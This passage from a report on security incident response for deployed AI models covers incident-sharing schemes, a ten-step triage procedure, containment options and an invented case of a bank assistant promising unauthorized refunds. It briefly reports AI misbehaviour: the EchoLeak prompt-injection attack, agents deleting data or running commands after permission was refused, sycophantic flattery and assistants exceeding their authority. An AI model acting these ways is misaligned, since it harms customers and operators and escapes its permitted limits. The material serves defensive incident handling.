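| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Trusted contributors | Possible, though its authors emphasize attacks |
| AI Incident Database | The public | Good for a record of harm, weak on technical detail |
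| OECD's reporting framework | Governments and researchers | Good for comparing incidents across countries |

The security team should usually tell the vendor first. The vendor's support desk may treat one odd answer as a normal error, so the report should include how often the behavior occurs and how to reproduce it. The vendor also has reasons to keep a fault quiet and may not tell its other customers. If the team wants to warn them, it has to use another channel as well, after checking that its organization's contract with the vendor allows this.

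Sector sharing groups let competitors exchange warnings in confidence. FS-ISAC, the best known in finance, also took part in the MITRE project behind AI Incident Sharing. These groups are probably the fastest way to find out whether other banks saw the same change in the same week.

MITRE's scheme, launched in September 2024, lets trusted contributors exchange protected and anonymized data about real incidents. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) lists details worth sharing, including the attacker, the affected system, its users and how the incident was detected. It compares the scheme to both MITRE's list of software vulnerabilities and a program for sharing aviation safety data. The aviation comparison fits behavioral incidents better because airlines learn a great deal from near misses and faults in which nobody meant any harm.

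The scheme builds on STIX 2.1, a standard format that security tools use to exchange threat intelligence. STIX has ready-made objects for attackers, malware and vulnerabilities, but none for a model's behavior. It allows extensions, so a sharing group could add the fields above. Members would have to update their tools to process the new fields, so a plain document may be more practical at first.

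An anonymized report should hide the identities of the reporting company and its customers but name the model. Other teams can't do much with a report that "a leading model" became too agreeable in the spring. An unusual tool or job title can still identify the company, so someone should check the report for such details before sending it.

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm, many from the press, and anyone can submit one. It accepts incidents that involved no attacker, but news stories rarely include the snapshot or the system prompt. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news, and has proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, only seven of them mandatory. The European Commission (2025) aims to align its own incident reporting with that framework where possible, so a company that records those criteria may save work later. The database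 and the monitor are better for studying trends than for warning another SOC on the day of an incident.

### Why a CVE number rarely fits

Security teams usually refer to a software flaw by its CVE number, which comes from a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Vendors, customers and scanning tools all use the same number, so it is clear when they are referring to the same flaw. Model behavior has no equivalent identifier, and two companies may describe the same fault so differently that neither finds the other's report.

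A CVE number identifies a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product. Flattery usually harms none of these. Some behaviors do, such as an agent deleting data, but there may still be no exploit. A CVE entry also normally lists affected versions, so that customers can check what they have installed and apply a patch. A hosted model may change without a new version name, and the behavior may occur in 2% of answers with one system prompt and never with another. An update could reduce that rate to 0.5%, which would make it hard to list the behavior as fixed.

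CVE numbers suit some flaws in the software around a model. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, got one in 2025. It let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an email with hidden instructions. A flaw that lets a coding tool run a command after the user has refused permission might also qualify, because a developer can repair and test the failed permission check regardless of why the model proposed the command.

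For other problems, researchers have proposed a broader category of AI flaws that would include violations of safety policies as well as security policies. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for standard flaw reports and for disclosure programs that protect good-faith researchers from legal action. They also wanted a way to send each report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw, since a prompt that triggers a flaw in one model often does so in others.

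The standard report is the easiest of these ideas to adopt, because a customer and a vendor can agree on a form without waiting for anyone else. Passing reports between developers would help more people, but someone would have to sort them. Models produce bad answers every day, and a center that accepted every screenshot would soon have more reports than it could review, like an overloaded SOC. Requiring a measured rate and reproduction steps would filter out many weak reports, but it would also exclude users who saw something alarming once and could not reproduce it.

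A numbering scheme would also need a rule for when two reports describe the same flaw. Two software bugs are usually the same if one code change fixes both. It is much less clear whether three models that flatter their users to different degrees, and for different reasons, should share a number. If each combination of model snapshot and behavior had its own number, with links between similar entries, customers could at least find the reports about the model they run.

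## A triage procedure, worked through on one example

The cases support a ten-step procedure for handling an alert about a deployed model. The analyst on shift can do the first three steps without specialist knowledge of language models, and should usually finish them within an hour. Much of the advice appears in OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) or in guidance from CoSAI and Microsoft. The last column of the table shows which advice is published and which is inferred from the cases.

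| Step | Case that supports it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the evidence | Someone deleted many of Grok's posts within hours in May 2025 | Published by CoSAI |
| 2. Decide whether harm is continuing, and contain it | Grok kept posting for over three hours in July 2025 after staff saw the problem | Published by Microsoft and CoSAI |
| 3. Treat an attack as possible until checks make it unlikely | Grok's two episodes looked alike, but only one began with an unauthorized change | OWASP asks whether the event is an attack or a malfunction; the starting assumption is an inference |
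| 4. Find the layer that changed | Serving faults made Claude's answers worse in 2025 while the model stayed the same | Inference |
| 5. Measure the rate | Claude's routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests, so users' reports conflicted | Inference |
| 6. Set severity | Each complaint about GPT-4o's flattery looked minor by itself | Scoring rule published by OWASP; the estimate of exposure is an inference |
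| 7. Assign an owner | OpenAI's incident leaders in July 2026 did not know what colleagues had seen in May | Published by Meghnagi and colleagues; the moment of handover is an inference |
| 8. Contact the vendor | OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their incidents within a day by comparing records | Published by OWASP |
| 9. Decide on notification | Philadelphia's police learned of Claude's false tip after 81 days | Published by OWASP, and sometimes required by law |
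| 10. Set conditions for closing, then watch | OpenAI's agents were back on the internet soon after the July 2026 restart | Watch period published by Microsoft; numerical conditions are an inference |

In the first two steps, responders can usually follow both CoSAI, which puts forensic copies before containment, and Microsoft, which puts containment before investigation, because saving a transcript takes a minute or two and an investigation can take days. The exception is when an agent is destroying data, as at PocketOS, and responders have to revoke the credentials first.

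CoSAI's list of things to copy includes the model's weights, which a customer that rents its model doesn't have. The customer can save a few hundred of the faulty version's answers instead.

In step 3, the analyst has to check for an attacker by hand, because automated flags don't settle whether there was an attack. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* describes a playbook in which a positive result from a jailbreak detector is only a possible signal. The playbook also lists more than 50 Copilot events per hour from one user as worth checking, although heavy users, automated workflows and tests can produce the same pattern. Clean results make an attack less likely, but evidence of an innocent cause, such as a vendor's update on the day the complaints began, is much stronger.

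Scoring severity is the sixth step, but the analyst needs a rough estimate from the start to choose a containment measure. That estimate should be provisional until someone has measured the rate.

### Containment options, from mildest to strongest

The table orders seven options by how much of the service they change.

| Option | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | A few minutes' work; may alter unrelated answers | The model follows the new line only some of the time |
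| Filter the output | Holds back some good answers | Misses bad answers with unexpected wording; poor at recognizing flattery |
| Require human approval | Staff time and slower service | Reviewers approve without reading when requests pile up |
| Remove tools | The assistant can no longer complete some tasks | Does nothing about harmful speech; an agent may find another credential |
| Return to an earlier snapshot | Loses recent repairs and features | The vendor may have retired it, or the fault may lie in another layer |
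| Switch to another model | New tests and prompts; quality may fall | The replacement has faults of its own |
| Shut the application down | Customers and staff lose the service | Nothing is ready to replace it, or nobody on shift has the authority |

A team should start with the mildest option that would stop the current harm, and it doesn't have to try the options in order. A new line in the system prompt may be enough for an assistant that has begun to recommend a competitor, but it would be a reckless response to an agent that is deleting records.

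Agents allow finer steps. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends pausing a suspect agent's tools or switching the agent to a dry run, in which it proposes actions but the system doesn't carry them out. A dry run is especially useful because the analyst can see what the agent would have done next. Meghnagi and colleagues say a team should be able to cut an agent off from a single connector (its link to one other system) within minutes, without redeploying the whole application.

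Many organizations are not ready to use the strongest option, halting the system. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, security, privacy and related fields. Of these, 56% did not know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% thought it could do so within an hour. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* adds that 39% did not know whether a documented shutdown process existed. Some of these people are auditors who may not know what the operations team can do. But the analyst on the night shift may not know either, so the playbook should name who can halt each system and on what grounds.

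A shutdown also requires a substitute for the model. Another survey of AI in critical infrastructure titled *SoK* (2026) calls for a reduced or manual service that operators can fall back on. Most companies have less at stake than a power grid, but a shop that closed its phone line when it introduced a chatbot would also need a substitute before it could shut the chatbot down.

#### Automatic containment

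Software can contain an incident faster than a person, though with more mistakes. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated the response to 73 attack cases from a two-day run. When a person reviewed every alert, the simulated team contained 32 cases in a median time of 28.7 minutes. When a language model could isolate suspects and close alerts by itself, the median fell to 8.9 minutes and human reviews fell from 76 a day to 6.

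However, the automatic system contained only 17 cases, partly because the model closed some real attacks as harmless. It also took 16 actions a day, and 2 of them affected innocent activity, such as an engineer working on an incident. A stricter confidence threshold only reduced these mistakes to 1.3 a day. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* concludes that automation suits a narrow set of high-confidence actions with limited reach.

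The simulation covered attacks, but the conclusion probably applies to behavioral incidents too. Holding back an answer that offers a customer money is narrow and easy to reverse, so a program can do it. A person should decide whether to change models or close the service. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts that companies will let agents repair live systems and that one day the agents will make a complicated fault worse. The people who take over will then have to understand both the original fault and the failed repairs.

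### Microsoft's three stages of remediation

Microsoft divides containment and repair into three stages. In the first hour, the "stop the bleed" stage, responders block known bad inputs, apply filters or restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for the wider pattern and extend these measures to thousands of related items, using automation because people can't review so many. Finally, they fix the problem at its source, for example by updating a classifier or adjusting the model. This can take much longer, which Microsoft considers acceptable because the earlier stages have already reduced the harm. After each stage, responders check that the measures are still working.

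A SOC has to adapt these stages for behavioral incidents. If nobody provoked the fault, responders have to filter the model's outputs because there is no bad input to block. During the next 24 hours, they should search for other people who received the same kind of answer, rather than for variations on an attack.

The final repair depends on who controls the faulty layer. According to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026), deployers can disable an application or integration and coordinate with the provider, while the provider can retrain the model, return to a known safe version or restrict what its agents can do. A deployer may therefore have to rely on its own filters for months while it waits for the provider to fix the model.

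Microsoft calls block lists a losing proposition as a permanent solution because attackers adapt. A filter may last longer against a fault that no attacker provoked, but the next update could change the wording of the model's output enough to get past the filter.

### Who should own a behavioral incident

Assigning an owner is hard. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) observes that an agent's harmful action may implicate the model, the prompt's author, the tool's owner or the manager who gave approval, and that no standard chart of responsibilities settles the matter. Meghnagi and colleagues count at least four natural owners: the SOC, the AI platform team, the application's owner and the privacy or legal office. When ISACA asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm, 28% of respondents said the board or executives, 18% said the chief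 information or technology officer, 13% said the chief information security officer and 20% didn't know.

IBM's *From SOC to AI-SOC* proposes extending the SOC to all AI incidents. It argues that companies almost always treat odd model behavior as an engineering problem, so nobody asks whether an attacker caused it. The argument is sound, although IBM sells security software and would benefit if SOCs took on more. A product team whose chatbot starts promising refunds will probably adjust the prompt, and may never check whether someone planted a false policy in the document store.

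The alternative is to leave behavior to the product, reliability or safety teams, which would call in the SOC only if they suspected an attack. A forecast in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* gives this some support. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research company Gartner, expects at least 80% of unauthorized AI transactions to come from internal policy violations or misguided AI behavior rather than attacks. Most of the AI cases that security analysts handled would then involve no adversary. Porter doesn't conclude that the SOC should stay out, though, and wants legal, compliance, human resources and business staff to join the triage.

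Alert overload is the best reason to keep behavioral incidents out of the SOC. Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that large companies get more than 3,000 alerts a day, that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep up, and that in many organizations nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated. Suppose an assistant handles 4,000 conversations a day and gets 2% of them wrong. If each of those 80 mistakes became a 15-minute ticket, the SOC would have another 20 hours of work a day, or two and a half eight-hour shifts.

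Analysts may also lack the skills to judge whether an answer about mortgage fees is wrong. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that a shortage of skilled staff was the most common challenge, though only 14% of the 444 respondents cited it.

But the SOC is often the only team on duty at night. SANS (2025) found that most SOCs have round-the-clock cover, and they can usually suspend an account or revoke a credential at any hour. In Crowley's survey, 77% said that problems reported by users trigger a response from their SOC, so complaints about an assistant will reach many SOCs even if another team is officially responsible for it. Having a SOC on duty at night helps less where the night cover comes from an outside company, which Crowley describes as common. A contractor may be able to isolate a laptop but have no authority to change a client's system prompt.

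The SOC is better placed to handle the first hour, and the product team to handle what follows. The SOC should therefore take the first three steps and keep the case if an attack remains plausible. Otherwise, it should pass the case to the application's owner, but only after a named person has accepted it. Both teams should work in the same ticket because information can get lost in a handover, as it did between OpenAI's teams in 2026.

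Ordinary mistakes should go straight to the product team's queue so that they don't overload the SOC. The SOC should get an alert only if the rate of bad answers jumps, an agent acts outside its task, or someone reports serious harm.

The SOC also needs someone to call at night. For companies with 200 to 2,000 employees, OWASP suggests that machine learning engineers and data scientists take weekly turns as "model-on-call". For smaller companies, it suggests a response group of five to seven people, with a security analyst also serving as the AI specialist and an outside company providing round-the-clock cover.

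### An invented example: a bank's assistant promises refunds

This example uses an invented bank whose assistant handles 4,000 conversations a day about disputed fees. The assistant may open a dispute, but only staff may promise a refund. The application calls the model through an alias, and early on Tuesday the vendor points that alias at a new snapshot.

At 19:40, after the product team has gone home, the help desk forwards two complaints to the SOC. Both customers say the assistant promised them a refund that the call center then refused to pay.

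#### The first hour

The analyst saves both transcripts, including the full text that the application sent to the model, and suspends deletion of the day's conversations.

Harm is continuing because the assistant is still talking to customers. Removing its tools wouldn't help, since it can promise refunds without them. Having staff approve every conversation, at one minute each, would take about 67 hours of work a day. Shutting the assistant down would send thousands of people to the phone lines. At 20:10, the analyst turns on an output filter that the bank had already prepared. It holds back any offer of a refund and tells the customer that staff will review the dispute.

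One of the two transcripts has a jailbreak flag. The customer had typed "ignore what your colleague told me", which was a complaint about the call center. The two customers have no apparent connection, the fee policy the assistant retrieves hasn't changed since March, and nobody has edited the system prompt. The vendor's changelog lists that morning's change to the alias. At 20:45 the analyst records that an attack is unlikely.

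#### The size of the increase

The on-call engineer sends each of the 600 different questions about disputed fees in the bank's probe set once. The engineer uses a copy of the application with the new filter off, because the filter would hide the behavior. The assistant promises a refund in 33 answers, up from 12 of 600 the week before. The engineer then switches to the earlier snapshot, which the vendor still offers, keeps the current prompt and documents, and sends the same questions again. The earlier snapshot promises a refund in 11 answers, so the new snapshot is the likely cause.

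The rate has risen from 2% to 5.5%. To see whether chance could explain this, the engineer pools the old and new samples, which gives 45 promises in 1,200 answers, or 3.75%. The standard error of the difference is

√[0.0375 × 0.9625 × (1/600 + 1/600)] ≈ 0.011

Dividing the increase of 0.035 by this standard error gives a *z* of about 3.2. If the model had not changed, a difference this large in either direction would occur about once in 700 comparisons.

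If the probe rate holds in real traffic, an increase of 3.5 percentage points means about 140 more promises a day across 4,000 conversations. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points, or roughly 55 to 225 extra promises a day.

The engineer also tries the filter on the 33 bad answers, and it catches 27. At that rate, about 40 of the 220 promises expected each day would still reach customers. The filter was a good choice for the first hour, but the bank needs a stronger measure.

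#### Severity and handover

The bank's analyst scores the incident on the five dimensions of OWASP's matrix.

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI functionality and performance | 2 | Most answers are still correct |
| Integrity and confidentiality of data | 1 | No data lost or exposed |
| Operational availability | 1 | The service is running normally |
| Reputation and finance | 3 | The bank may have to honor up to 220 promises a day |
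| Remediation effort | 2 | The earlier snapshot is still available |

The incident therefore rates 3, or high. With an average fee of $30, the promises would cost at most $6,600 a day, a small sum for a bank. The analyst chose 3 mainly because of the legal and reputational risk, as in the Air Canada case. Working from only two complaints, with no estimate of the rate, the analyst would probably have scored this dimension 1 or 2.

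OWASP's sample targets for a critical incident, which scores 4, are under 15 minutes to begin containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. The bank's target for beginning to contain an incident that scores 3 is one hour, and the analyst took 30 minutes.

The analyst phones the on-call manager for digital services, who accepts the ticket at 22:00. The manager approves reverting to the earlier snapshot, and the engineer makes the change by 22:30, using the snapshot's fixed name instead of the alias. The filter stays on because the earlier version's replies also contained some promises.

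#### The next day

On Wednesday the product team searches the stored conversations for other affected customers. Between the update and the filter, the assistant promised a refund in 136 of 3,400 conversations about disputed fees, or 4%. On the previous Tuesday, it did so in 52 of 3,500, or about 1.5%. Customers evidently push less hard than the probes do, and the true increase was about 100 promises a day instead of 140.

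The bank decides to honor all 136 promises, at a cost of about $4,080, and staff contact the customers. In the search, the bank also found that the assistant was making unauthorized promises before the update. If the previous Tuesday was typical, it made about 1,500 in the month before it. The manager opens a separate ticket for this problem, because returning to the earlier snapshot would not have solved it.

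The team also sends the vendor a report with both snapshot names, the times in UTC, the counts and ten sample questions that contain no customer data. The team asks for the cause and, as OWASP advises, a written closure statement. The bank's legal team finds no outage and no loss of personal data, concludes that the bank doesn't have to notify a regulator, and records its reasons. The SOC sends a short warning to the banking industry's information-sharing group.

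#### Repair and closure

On Friday the vendor replies that it deliberately made the new snapshot more accommodating toward dissatisfied users and won't reverse the change. It will retire the earlier snapshot in 90 days, so the bank has to make the new one safe for its own purposes.

The product team rewrites the system prompt to state who may promise refunds and to give the assistant approved wording for disputes. Before testing it, the manager decides that the new snapshot's rate may be at most one percentage point above the earlier snapshot's 2%. With the new prompt and the filter off, the assistant makes 9 promises in 600 answers. The best estimate is now half a point below the old rate, and the upper end of the 90% confidence interval is about three-quarters of a point above it.

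Meghnagi and colleagues advise teams to repeat their standard tests after every repair, because a change can affect behavior that seems unrelated. A prompt that discourages promises might also make the assistant discourage valid disputes. The team tests for this separately and finds no change.

Four weeks after the incident, the bank moves to the new snapshot, again specifying it by its fixed name, and monitors it for 30 days, long enough to include the day each month when the bank charges most of its fees. Every day a program counts the promises in live conversations, including those the filter holds back. With 4,000 conversations a day and a rate of 1.5%, the daily figure has a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, so a rise of one point would be noticeable within a day.

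The manager will close the ticket after 30 days without such a rise if staff have reached all 136 customers and the new snapshot has a review date in the inventory. CoSAI recommends a review meeting within one to two weeks of resolution. At that meeting, the bank will also have to discuss why nobody noticed the earlier promises.
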